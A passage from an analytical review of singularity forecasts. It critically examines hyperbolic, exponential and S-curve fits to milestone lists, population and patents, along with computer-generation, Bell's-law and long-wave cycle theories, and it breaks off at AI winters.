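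His evidence consists of two charts. The first uses Modis's data on milestones from the Big Bang era to the Internet. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The second covers 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century and shows how many instructions per second 1,000 dollars would buy, adjusted for inflation.

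The machines belong to five paradigms. The first was the electromechanical equipment used for the American census of 1890, and the second was relays, as in the British machine that helped break German codes. The next three were vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, to which Moore's law applies. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this pattern of shrinking doubling times double exponential growth.

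An appendix to his later book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives this pattern from the two feedbacks. In simplified form, let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N the money spent on computing. New knowledge accumulates in proportion to both:

dW/dt = a · N · W

If N is constant, W grows exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially at the rate b, the logarithm of W grows exponentially:

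log W(t) = constant + (a · N₀/b) · exp(b·t)

N₀ is the initial spending. W rises faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Kurzweil acknowledges in the 2001 essay that growth rates stay finite and that the singularity looks like a rupture only from the viewpoint of present-day humans. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred equations of this kind because he thought a finite world could not produce infinite knowledge.

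The milestone chart doesn't fit this law very well. Exponential growth would appear as a curve on two logarithmic axes, but the chart shows a straight line, which means hyperbolic growth. Kelly pointed out that such a line has its singularity at the present, though Kurzweil didn't take the chart that literally.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's two best-known dates come from the price of computation. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) sets the date of the singularity in a chapter on the brain's computing capacity, under the heading "The Limits of Computation". Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, extended the trend in speed per dollar, and concluded that $1,000 would buy that much computing by around 2020.

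Hardware alone doesn't produce a thinking machine, so he also made a forecast about software. He expected brain scanning to lead to an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives a broader version of his claim, in which AI matches people at everything they can do by that year. The gap of about four years between the brain model and 2029 is his judgement of how long the remaining work would take, and doesn't come from either chart.

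Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2045. The appendix gets a figure of about that size by combining the growth in computing per dollar with the resources available for computation, which were already about a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold, and his formula has no special point in 2045, unlike Schmidhuber's, which has one in 2040. Someone who considered a millionfold advantage transformative enough would get an earlier date from the same curve.

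This kind of forecast is much more sensitive to the assumed growth rate than to the estimate of the brain's capacity. The roboticist Hans Moravec put that capacity at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. If speed per dollar doubles every year, the difference shifts the date by less than seven years, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. But a further billionfold increase takes 30 years if speed per dollar doubles every year and 60 if it doubles every two years.

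Kurzweil's arithmetic for both dates, 2029 and 2045, doesn't depend on the milestone chart. The milestones support his more general claim that acceleration is a law of evolution, so a new technology will replace each exhausted one. He needed such a claim because he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, well before either date. The succession of five computing paradigms gives the claim some support that doesn't depend on cosmic history, but it contains only four transitions. A reader could accept the price chart, doubt the law and conclude that growth would slow when chips reached their limits. A flaw in the milestone list, such as the effect of memory, doesn't by itself show that either date is wrong.

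### Population and the date of Doomsday

Researchers had fitted hyperbolas to history long before Kurzweil. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the formula that they fitted to world population from the year 1 to 1958, with slightly rounded constants. If N is in millions of people,

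N(t) = 215,000 / (2026 − t)

The formula gives one billion people in 1811, two billion in 1918, four billion in 1972 and eight billion in 1999. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Schmidhuber's sequence. A population grows this way if its yearly increase is proportional to the square of its size. Bellina and colleagues derive the square from the number of possible pairs of people, which is roughly N²/2 in a population of N.

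The formula gives infinitely many people at the date in the title. The curve had fitted almost two thousand years of data reasonably well, but there were only 7.8 billion people in 2020. It also fails in the distant past, giving a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Hyperbolas through milestone lists

Forecasters can fit a curve to population figures directly, but they first have to convert a list of milestones into rates. They usually do this by dividing one by the number of years between neighbouring events, so a gap of 45 years becomes a rate of about 0.022 milestones per year. They then fit a hyperbola to these rates. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, and Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of history, have done much of this work.

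Panov's list contains 20 "phase transitions", beginning with the origin of life about four billion years ago. Its most recent entries are an information revolution in about 1950, when most workers in industrial countries moved into services and information, and the collapse of the Communist bloc in about 1990. Bellina and colleagues report the following fits to Modis's canonical milestones, which Kurzweil also used, and to Panov's list:

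Modis's list: milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list: milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

If each rate is dated to the start of its gap, the numerators correspond to ratios of about 0.51 and 0.47 between one gap and the next, both close to Schmidhuber's one half. The agreement is striking because one list ends with the Internet and the other with a political collapse. But both lists end in the 1990s after a gap of 40 or 45 years, and a hyperbola with a ratio near one half always reaches its limit about one such gap after the last event. The last gap alone therefore puts the limit in the 2030s. The fits give slightly earlier dates because they also use the older milestones.

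Bellina and colleagues propose that the hyperbolic shape arises because innovations are combinations of existing things. A collection of M elements has 2ᴹ possible combinations, so each new element doubles the number of possibilities. If longer combinations are harder to realise, each new element multiplies the rate of innovation by a smaller but still fixed factor, which they estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. Because the rate rises by the same factor at each milestone, the gaps shrink by a constant ratio.

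This explains the pattern only if milestones act as ingredients of later milestones. That is plausible for the transistor and the Internet but hard to believe for an asteroid collision and the first primates. Bellina and colleagues count every combination because, they say, they know of no specific mechanism behind the transitions. The number 1.67 comes from fitting the same dates the theory is meant to explain, so it isn't independent evidence for the theory.

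### Patents

Patent records are a better test of the combination theory, since an office records each invention as it arrives and no historian has to remember it. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, studied American patents filed between 1835 and 2010. In their simplest model, any two existing inventions can combine to form a new one, so the number of patents N grows according to

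dN/dt = μ · N^(1+z)

where μ is the rate at which inventions combine. If z is 0, growth is exponential. If z is 1, as it should be when pairs combine freely, growth is hyperbolic. They chose a possible end date, fitted the other two constants, repeated this for different end dates and kept the one that fitted best. The result was 2027, with z at about 1.14.

This fit used only the last part of the record, from about 1980. Solé and colleagues found three periods with different growth laws: roughly exponential growth during the industrial revolution, slower than exponential growth for much of the time between then and the late twentieth century, and hyperbolic growth most recently. They admit that deciding which part of the series to use is difficult, since changes in patent office policy also affected the numbers. They give an error for the exponent but not for the date.

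They then examined what happens when inventions go out of date. If old inventions lose their usefulness slowly, a singularity is still possible, provided that each new invention draws on enough earlier ones. If inventions instead have a typical useful lifetime, there is no singularity. The number of patents grows almost hyperbolically at first, but as obsolete inventions accumulate, growth eventually becomes linear. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the early phase would therefore predict a date for a singularity that never happens.

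Bellina and colleagues also analysed American patents but found no singularity. They fitted an exponential to the record from 1900 onward. The number of codes that the patent office uses to classify technologies grew roughly linearly until 1980, and the number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes. Both teams believe that inventions arise from combinations, and both used records from the same office, but they disagree about whether there is an end date. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting different periods. The same data can show exponential growth over a century and a faster rise over its last three decades, and the 2027 date depends on giving those three decades priority.

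### How wide the error bounds are

Four of these calculations give dates between 2026 and 2029, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is also 2029. The dates come from different data, but they no longer agreed when Bellina and colleagues updated the data and fitted their own versions of the curves. The original agreement is therefore not good evidence that something will happen then.

| Series | Earlier date | Refit by Bellina and colleagues |
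|---|---|---|
| Modis's canonical milestones | 2029 | 2058 ± 17.8 years |
| Panov's phase transitions | 2027 | 2016 ± 2.9 years |
| World population | 2026 | 2084 ± 0.6 years |
| Economic output | 2005 (output per head) | 2048 ± 0.4 years |
| American patents | 2027 | No end date |

The date for Panov's list had already passed when they published it, which they take as a sign that the result depends strongly on where a list ends.

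Part of the change for Modis's list probably comes from a dating mistake. Bellina and colleagues treat his ages as years before 2020, although he counted them from about 2000. This puts the Internet at 2015 and the discovery of DNA's structure at 1970. Moving every event back by 20 years would leave the gaps unchanged and shift the end date from 2058 to 2038, which agrees with the earlier estimate of 2029 within the stated error.

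The margin of 17.8 years also shows how much depends on a single gap. Bellina and colleagues fix their curve to the 45-year gap between nuclear energy and the Internet and fit the slope to the rest of the series. Their stated error in the slope would move the end date by only about a year, but changing the 45-year gap by five years moves it by about ten. Modis's dates for the same two milestones come from clusters of events and from judgements about when people felt their effects, so five years is well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

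For population, the stated error is misleadingly small. The refit gives 2084 with a margin of 0.6 years, but the earlier fit to the same kind of data gave 2026, almost a hundred such margins away. The margin describes how well the data determine the curve, assuming population growth is hyperbolic throughout the period. It doesn't account for the change in growth that occurred. Bellina and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from the 1960 paper. Charlemagne, using population data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity about 300 years later, and Napoleon about 30 years ahead. Selective memory can't explain these shifting dates, since the data are population figures.

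Chance adds further uncertainty. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, simulated hyperbolic growth with random shocks. Without shocks, growth reached a singularity after 25 periods. With moderate shocks, different runs reached it after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and some had not reached it after 200. Large shocks could also make hyperbolic growth look exponential. All of these runs followed the same law, so even a forecaster who knew the law exactly could not have given a reliable date, and in practice forecasters can observe only one run of history.

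### The defence that the curve holds for a limited range

Like Sandberg, most people who use these formulas take the infinity only as a sign that the formula has stopped applying. They argue that a curve can still describe a process well until then. Kendiukhov gives the example of world population growth, which a hyperbola described for a long period before it failed. His own model of self-improving AI gives a date of about 2030, which he presents as a lower bound.

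Ord argues that hyperbolic growth, like exponential growth, can be a useful model even though it can't continue forever. Biologists successfully use exponential growth to model the early growth of a population. A hyperbola will usually fail sooner, but the quantity it describes may increase by many orders of magnitude before then. For Ord, the model succeeds if it predicts that increase better than an equally simple alternative and explains why it happened.

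This defence works well for the curve but poorly for the convergence date. In Schmidhuber's case, if the halving ratio holds for one more step, it predicts a revolution in about 2015, and if it holds for two, it predicts another in about 2027. Neither forecast depends on the ratio holding near 2040, but the convergence date does, because it is calculated by adding up all the remaining gaps, including the very short ones to which, under this defence, the rule doesn't apply.

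The end date could still be useful as a deadline by which growth must have departed from the formula. For population, the deadline was correct but not very informative, because growth had departed from the curve by about 1970, more than half a century before it. Bellina and colleagues reject even this use. Their equations contain no limits on resources or anything else that would cause a slowdown, so they see no reason for the end date to be related to one.

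They also argue that the singularity is an artefact of treating time as continuous, because real milestones are separate events and a calculation in discrete steps can continue past the supposed end date. Using their dates for Modis's list, they put the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the singularity of 2058. But their method advances one milestone at a time, and each gap is about 0.66 times the one before. By the formula for a constant ratio, such gaps add up to a limit in about 2103, so their calculation only postpones the singularity. It would disappear only if the gaps stopped shrinking or shrank too slowly to meet Ord's Zeno condition.

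Ord thinks something like this is likely for AI, because designing, training and testing a new system always takes some minimum time. As AI took over more of the research, the time per generation would fall and progress would be faster than exponential. Once that time reached its minimum, progress would become exponential again, though much faster than before. As the systems approached the limits of what was possible, the curve would flatten into a logistic. Forecasters can't tell from the early part of such a curve where it will bend. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period, however fast they rise, can't show whether a process is heading for a singularity.

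## Forecasts from an S-curve through the milestones

Ord warns that the early part of a curve can't show where it will bend, and this applies to lists of milestones too. Modis thinks the bend is already visible. He starts from the same kind of list as Schmidhuber and Kurzweil but fits an S-curve to it. On his curve, change is fastest at about the present, and later milestones come increasingly far apart.

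### From gaps to complexity

An S-curve needs a quantity that grows, and a milestone has only a date. Modis supplied the quantity in 2002 with a definition. He takes a milestone to be more important the more complexity it adds, and also the longer the world then goes on unchanged:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

He then assumes that all canonical milestones are equally important. If I is their common importance and T is the wait until the next milestone,

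complexity added = I / T

The units are arbitrary, so he can set I to 1. In his 2025 list, 55 years separate modern physics from nuclear energy, so modern physics added 1/55, or 0.018, units of complexity. AI followed the Internet after 28 years, so the Internet added 1/28, or 0.036, about twice as much. Each value is calculated only from the gap between milestones, without any measurement of complexity.

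Oddly, a milestone's complexity depends on the date of the next one. In the earlier fit, the Internet's complexity was 0.0265 because the next milestone was due 38 years later. Modis then decided that AI had arrived in 2023, ten years early, which he notes raised the Internet's complexity by about a third. AI has no complexity value yet, so the 14 milestones provide only 13 data points.

The formula also can't produce a fall in complexity. Since 1/T is always positive, every milestone adds complexity, however long the wait after it. In 2002 Modis accordingly described the peak of his curve as the time when complexity grows fastest. By 2025 he was treating the same bell-shaped curve as complexity itself, and wrote that it is "about to begin decreasing". He justifies the new reading by linking complexity to the growth of entropy, but under his own formula a falling curve means only that milestones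 are getting further apart.

### The fit of 2025

The slope of a logistic curve is bell-shaped. Modis fits this bell to the 13 values:

complexity added by milestone x = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone's number, from 1 for fire to 14 for AI. The centre of the bell is x₀, its steepness is α, and M is the total complexity added by all milestones, past and future. The fit gives α = 0.7907, M = 0.1945 and x₀ = 13.75, with an R² of 0.985. This centre lies three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, at about 2016. The 2002 fit put the centre at around 1990.

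He gets dates by turning the complexities back into gaps between milestones. The forecast for AI is 0.0350, and 1/0.0350 is about 29 years, so the next milestone is due in 2052. That milestone should add 0.0250, which puts the following one 40 years later, in 2092.

| Milestone | Complexity, all events | Wait for the next | Year, all events | Year, major events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (AI) | 0.0350 | 29 years | 2023 | 2023 |
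| 15 | 0.0250 | 40 years | 2052 | 2050 |
| 16 | 0.0140 | 71 years | 2092 | 2085 |
| 17 | 0.0068 | 147 years | 2163 | 2142 |

Modis suggests that milestone 15 could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The last column comes from a separate fit to the major events, which has similar constants (a steepness of 0.8119, a centre of 13.71 and an R² of 0.980) and gives similar dates. The agreement is a weak check, because the major events are part of the full list and, as he notes, largely determine where that list's clusters fall.

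The published constants for all events don't quite produce the published dates. With them, the formula gives AI a complexity of 0.038 and puts the next three milestones in 2049, 2082 and 2135 instead of 2052, 2092 and 2163. The text says that AI should add slightly more complexity than the Internet, which is true of 0.038 but not of the published 0.0350. A centre of about 13.2 would reproduce the published complexities much better. The study doesn't explain the difference. The dates are sensitive to the centre, since moving it by about half a milestone moves the third forecast by 28 years.

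### Counting in milestones instead of years

Plotted against calendar time, the record since the domestication of fire would stay flat for hundreds of thousands of years and then rise almost vertically. Modis concluded that no logistic or exponential function of time could describe it, so his horizontal axis counts milestones instead of years. Each milestone takes up the same width, whether the next one came 28 or 433,000 years later.

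In the exponential that Modis argues against, complexity grows by a constant percentage per milestone rather than per year. The gaps between milestones then shrink by a constant ratio, which is Schmidhuber's rule. In calendar time this growth is hyperbolic, so complexity reaches infinity at a finite date. In Modis's 2002 exponential fit, each gap was about 0.47 times the one before, and all future milestones would have arrived within 26 years.

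The bell also looks different when turned back into years. With the published constants,

gap after milestone x = 6.5 × (2 + e^u + e^(−u)) years, where u = 0.79 × (x − 13.75)

The bracket is smallest at the centre, where it equals 4, so no gap can be shorter than 26 years. After the centre, the gaps lengthen in the same proportions as they shrank before it. That symmetry comes from the formula, because all 13 data points lie before the centre. The dates would also fit a long plateau with a milestone about every 26 years, or a much gentler decline in the rate of milestones. A logistic curve can't take either shape.

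Both axes of the graph come from the same list, so adding an event raises the complexity at that point and renumbers every later milestone.

### What equal importance does to the result

Modis defended the assumption of equal importance with the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of all milestones account for four fifths of all complexity. He argued that if a list includes only the top fifth, every item on it is very important, and the differences between them are small by comparison. But if the rule holds, the biggest milestones should differ from one another a great deal. In the statistical distribution the rule comes from, the same split holds again within the top fifth, so 4 percent of the items account for 64 percent of the total.

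Adding a single event shows how much the assumption matters. The 2025 list puts social media in the same cluster as AI. If social media were a separate milestone dated 2009, the 28-year gap after the Internet would become two 14-year gaps, and one step of 0.036 would become two steps of 0.071. The complexity added between 1995 and 2023 would be four times as large, with no change in what happened during those years. Any other date within that period would increase it even more.

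When Modis compared his sources in 2002 and one author listed more milestones than another for the same period, he scaled the longer list down until both gave the same total. To keep the total the same here, the Internet and social media would each need a quarter of the importance that the Internet had alone. The single canonical list has no such correction, because all its milestones must be equally important.

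Removing the Internet has a different effect. It leaves 72 years between nuclear energy and AI, so nuclear energy would add only 0.014, less than the 0.018 of modern physics. Complexity would then have peaked with modern physics, more than a century ago. The midpoint also came out early, at around 1860, when Modis tried his method on Coren's list of 13 transitions, which has no milestone between printing and the digital computer. Modis called this "exceptionally good agreement" with his own 1990, given how coarse the list was, but added that the agreement must be partly luck. The 130-year difference is small relative to the age of the universe, but it determines whether a forecaster places the Internet in the rise or the decline.

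### How much the last few gaps decide

Six recent milestones largely determine Modis's fit, but one of them, AI, has no complexity value yet. The fit's three constants therefore depend mostly on five data points.

The evidence for a bend is even weaker. Up to the gap that follows the Industrial Revolution, each gap is on average 0.4 times the one before. The gap after modern physics is 0.43 times the one before, close to that average. Of the later ratios, only the last two, 0.80 and 0.64, are clearly higher, and they depend on the dates given to nuclear energy, the Internet and AI. The gaps had also shrunk more slowly at two earlier points, with ratios of 0.67 between rock art and the first cities and 0.70 in the centuries before the Renaissance. Both times they then went back to shrinking quickly.

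An ordinary least-squares fit to the first 12 values, leaving out the last, has an R² above 0.99, which is higher than that of the published fit to all 13. It puts the peak just before nuclear energy and the milestone after the Internet at about 2060. Modis identifies that milestone as AI and dates it to 2023. His own 2002 fit, which used the logarithms of the values and a longer list, came closer, giving 2033.

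A new milestone would change the curve just as much. If one arrived in 2030, AI would have added 1/7, or 0.143, about four times the forecast of 0.0350. The 13 earlier steps add up to 0.091, so the total would be 0.234, which is more than the 0.1945 that the fitted curve allows for all of human history and the future. Any milestone before about the middle of 2032 would push the total over that limit. One strength of the method is that its forecast can be proved wrong in this way. However, someone would still have to decide whether the 2030 event was as important as the Internet, and Modis gives no test for that beyond the judgement of the people who compile the lists.

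### What the high R² measures

The reciprocal of a long gap is close to zero. Each of the first nine values, covering the period from fire to the Industrial Revolution, is less than a tenth of the last one. The last three values account for 77 percent of the variation that R² measures, so any curve that stays near zero and then rises through those three points will have a high R².

An exponential fitted to the same 13 values by least squares also fits closely, with an R² of 0.98, almost the same as the bell's, although it has one constant fewer. It puts the next milestone in about 2040, after which the gaps keep shrinking until the milestones converge in about 2067. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports a higher R², 0.999, for a hyperbola through Modis's older dates, which reaches infinity in 2029. A high R² is therefore compatible both with a slowdown that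 has already begun and with a singularity in 2029. It also can't show that the dates are right, because it only measures how closely the curve fits values that depend on the compiler's choices.

The exponential overestimates most of the older milestones several times over. On a logarithmic scale these errors would count heavily against it, and this is the better argument for a bend. But that argument concerns only whether one ratio held for 700,000 years. A forecaster who thinks the ratio changed from about 0.4 to about 0.6 in the twentieth century can accept the whole record and still expect the gaps to keep shrinking.

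In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) criticised others for relying on R², because a steep straight line and an almost flat one are perfectly correlated even though one describes the other very poorly. In 2025 he guarded against this by also comparing the fitted values with the data directly. That comparison has a slope of 0.981 and an intercept close to zero, so the curve matches the data in height as well as shape.

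In 2002 Modis compared the two curves using a stricter measure, chi-square, which weighs each data point's distance from the curve against that point's stated error. The logistic fit better, but only with a confidence level of 70 percent, against 30 percent for the exponential. Modis later wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously", and in 2012 he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments". The 2025 study doesn't report an exponential fit for comparison.

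### Modis's case against a singularity

Modis's main argument, which doesn't depend on the milestones, is that all natural growth is logistic and that anyone who extends an exponential forever has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for the whole. Kurzweil accepts that his trends will eventually level off but expects this to happen long after 2045, so the two disagree about how much growth is left.

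To estimate that, Modis uses Kurzweil's remark that many technologies are now at the "knee" of an exponential, where growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no knee, as Modis showed by drawing the same curve at several vertical scales, each with its apparent knee in a different place. He therefore uses the word to mean the time when a trend begins to affect society seriously. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he puts that time between 10 and 13 percent of the final ceiling. Below 10 percent, he argues, a growing thing is too small to matter much, like a seedling that a rabbit can eat. Above 13 percent, the S-curve and the exponential already differ by 15 percent, which people would notice. A trend at its knee can therefore grow by a factor of only 7 to 10 before it stops.

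The estimate is less firm than this suggests. In 2006 Modis looked at world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, and found the knee anywhere from 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling. In 2012 he used the same three cases and got 7 to 13 percent. The figure for chips changed because he now expected three more doublings instead of five. Chips also contradict the estimate. If the Internet was already a world-changing milestone in 1995, the technology behind it had passed its knee by then. But at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew 256-fold by 2011, so the 1995 number was at most about 0.4 percent of the ceiling.

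Modis also used the knee to estimate when change would peak, by applying the argument to the milestones themselves. This put the midpoint at the fourth milestone after the Internet. Milestones would keep speeding up until about 2020, when a new one would arrive every half year, and then begin to slow. His logistic fit had the slowdown starting immediately, with 38 years until the next milestone. He considered the two estimates to be in good agreement, given how crude the methods were. Both describe an S-curve without a singularity, but they imply very different rates of change over the century, so accepting that growth must level off doesn't establish when it will.

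As direct evidence of slowing, Modis also found that a logistic fits the American economy since the 1920s about three times better than an exponential by chi-square, with growth due to slow from 2013. He also argues that societies restrain runaway trends without planning to. His example is that deaths from car accidents in the United States stayed close to 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years while the number of cars kept rising. These cases make it plausible that some growth limits itself, but an economy or a death rate approaching a ceiling is little evidence of when the next major invention will come.

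In the 2025 study, Modis suggests population growth as a cause of the peak in complexity. By his account, world population grew fastest in 1997, and complexity peaks about 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He says this is not proof. Each curve has a single peak, so some delay will always make the two line up.

### When one S-curve follows another

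Kurzweil answers that paradigms succeed one another, with a new S-curve beginning where the old one ends. Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but replies that periods of slow growth separate them and that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His 2012 chapter gives as examples the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves.

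The reply is consistent, but it weakens any date taken from a single curve, because a forecaster can't know whether the apparent ceiling belongs to a small curve or to the large one. The clearest case is Modis's own work on population. He got a ceiling of 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1.75 trillion, to be reached by about 2700, from data covering two thousand years. He also considered it quite possible that further S-curves would follow the present one. He cites a simulation study in which a ceiling estimated from early data could be wrong by as much as 75 percent, which is still far smaller than the difference between his two ceilings.

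Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the general objection that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but not necessarily at the time someone is analysing it. Its leading example is a curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's data on AI in early 2026. The next model released exceeded that curve.

The milestones may follow several curves. In 2002 Modis noticed seven smaller S-shaped steps inside his large S-curve. He drew them by eye because there were too few points to fit them properly. The last step, which he called "Scientific", made most of its rise between the Renaissance and modern physics. Six times in his data, the milestones came at roughly regular intervals at the end of a step and then began to crowd together again. The nearly equal gaps of 50 and 45 years in the twentieth century help produce the bend in his large curve, but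 they are also consistent with the end of a small step.

He expected the eighth step to go down because the large curve had reached its midpoint. Someone who doubts the large curve has no reason to expect a decrease, and could interpret the 28 years between the Internet and AI as the start of another rise.

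## Forecasts from recurring cycles in computing and AI

If progress comes as a series of S-curves, a forecaster may be able to date the next one from the spacing of the earlier ones. This assumes that progress rises and falls in cycles whose length is fixed or changes in a known way. Forecasters have claimed that new kinds of computer appear about once a decade and that economic cycles last about half a century. People who speak of "summers" and "winters" in AI research often don't say how long a cycle lasts.

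### Computer generations and Japan's fifth

The oldest of these schemes groups computers into generations by their components. The computer designer Gordon Bell (2007), in *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, dates the vacuum-tube generation from 1950, transistors from 1958, integrated circuits (several transistors on one chip) from 1965 and microprocessors (a whole processor on one chip) from 1971. These generations began 8, 7 and 6 years apart, so anyone extending the series in the early 1970s would have expected a fifth within a few years, but Bell has the fourth lasting until 2010.

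The numbering of computer generations was never precise. Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) quotes a director of the Japanese agency that planned the next generation, who counted large-scale integration as generation three and a half and very-large-scale integration as the fourth. Bell puts everything from the microprocessor onward in the fourth.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began studying a "Fifth Generation" computer in 1979. The name continued the series, but the planners defined the new machine by how it would work rather than by its components. Many processors would work in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a prototype with 1,000 processors, capable of between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second.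 The project started in 1982 and ran for eleven years instead of the planned ten. It cost about 54 billion yen, or $417 million according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

The FGCS researchers built machines with about 1,000 processors. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes programs whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and a theorem prover that settled open problems in a branch of algebra. But the major software ran only on these special machines. A committee appointed by MITI rated the results highly as research but judged them too far from the market's needs for companies to commercialize within a few years. The annual budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993, and much of the remaining work went into rewriting the software for ordinary computers.

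Evaluators disagreed about how to judge the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that it would be a total failure if judged by its economic impact so far, but he rejected that test for basic research. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, denied that industrial competitiveness was ever the goal. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, emphasized that the project had trained a generation of computer scientists, but acknowledged the criticism that it had naively tried to leapfrog conventional microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. Bell later generalized this criticism into a rule that general-purpose computers improve faster than specialised ones and eventually replace them.

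The commercial failure of the Fifth Generation shows how little the idea of generations can predict, though it doesn't refute the idea, because the project was a plan rather than a forecast. Three changes of component gave no reason to expect a machine for logical inference, and the planners had to decide for themselves what the next stage would be and when it would arrive. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* criticizes the timetable in particular, because nobody can plan ten years of basic research so tightly in advance.

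### Bell's law

In his own scheme, Bell argued that a new class of computer appears about once a decade. Each class is cheaper than the existing ones and has its own software, network and uses. Examples include minicomputers, personal computers and mobile phones.

The period of Bell's law follows from Moore's law. Bell assumes that transistor counts double every 18 months, so a chip has about 100 times as many transistors after ten years. Designers can then match the computer of a decade earlier with a small fraction of a chip and sell it to people who could not afford the original. If doubling took two years, that increase would take more than 13 years, and if doubling stopped, Bell's law would lose its main cause. Bell called Moore's law the principal basis for the rise and death of computer classes since 1971, although The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell*, a tribute to him, claims that Bell's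 law can't run out because it is about systems, not transistors.

The number of past cycles depends on what counts as a class. Without the subclasses, Bell's table has ten classes with starting dates between 1951 and 2005, or one every six years on average. The Next Platform assigns one technology to each decade, from mainframes in the 1960s to smartphones in the 2010s, which would make any history look regular.

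For the 2020s it suggests generative AI as the next entry in the list. This doesn't fit Bell's law, because Bell's new classes are small, cheap computers and generative AI depends on some of the most expensive computers ever built. Bell expected phone-sized devices to take over much of personal computing and tens of billions of wireless sensors to follow. For 2020, his table lists speech and vision functions on chips costing a few dollars.

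### Long waves

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev noticed that prices, interest rates, trade and the output of coal and iron seemed to rise and fall in waves of about 50 years. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) gives the dates usually assigned to these waves. The first began in about 1790, the second between 1844 and 1851, and the third between 1890 and 1896. Later writers added a fourth, which began between 1939 and 1950, and a fifth, which began between 1984 and 1991.

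Kondratiev also observed that important inventions are especially common in a downswing but come into large-scale use only in the next upswing. Joseph Schumpeter developed this into the theory that clusters of innovations cause the waves. In one common version, steel and electricity drove the third wave, oil and the car drove the fourth, and information technology drove the fifth. The theory suggests that forecasters could work out where the present wave stands and look among today's inventions for the technologies of the next one.

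In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez dates five technological revolutions from single events: Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, Stephenson's Rocket in 1829, Carnegie's steel plant in 1875, the Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. She argues that in each revolution, financiers first pour money into the new technology, often until a bubble bursts, and its benefits then spread through the economy. The revolutions began 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. The average gap of 50 years would put the next one in 2021, but the individual gaps differ from that average by 4 to 17 years.

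Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, combine long waves with a much slower sequence of three "production revolutions". The agrarian revolution took thousands of years and the industrial one lasted from the late fifteenth century to the early nineteenth. The third, which they call cybernetic, began in the 1950s with automation and information technology and should end in the 2060s or 2070s. It spans the fourth to sixth long waves.

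They expect its final phase to begin in the 2030s or 2040s with the spread of self-regulating systems, which respond intelligently to their surroundings and need little or no human input. These would include much of AI, but they expect medicine to lead because ageing populations and shrinking workforces will create the strongest demand there. Robotics, information technology and cognitive technology belong to a larger cluster around medicine. They chose medicine based on population forecasts and used the waves only to set the date. They published the scheme again in *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging* (2023).

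It isn't easy to tell whether a wave has peaked while it is still going on. Korotayev and Tsirel suggest that the fifth wave turned down between 2008 and 2010. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* uses the same theory but interprets the crisis of those years as a correction within an upswing and expects a decade of expansion.

### AI summers and winters

AI research has had two well-known collapses in funding and interest, known as AI winters. Popular histories usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 to 1993. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, boomed between the two.

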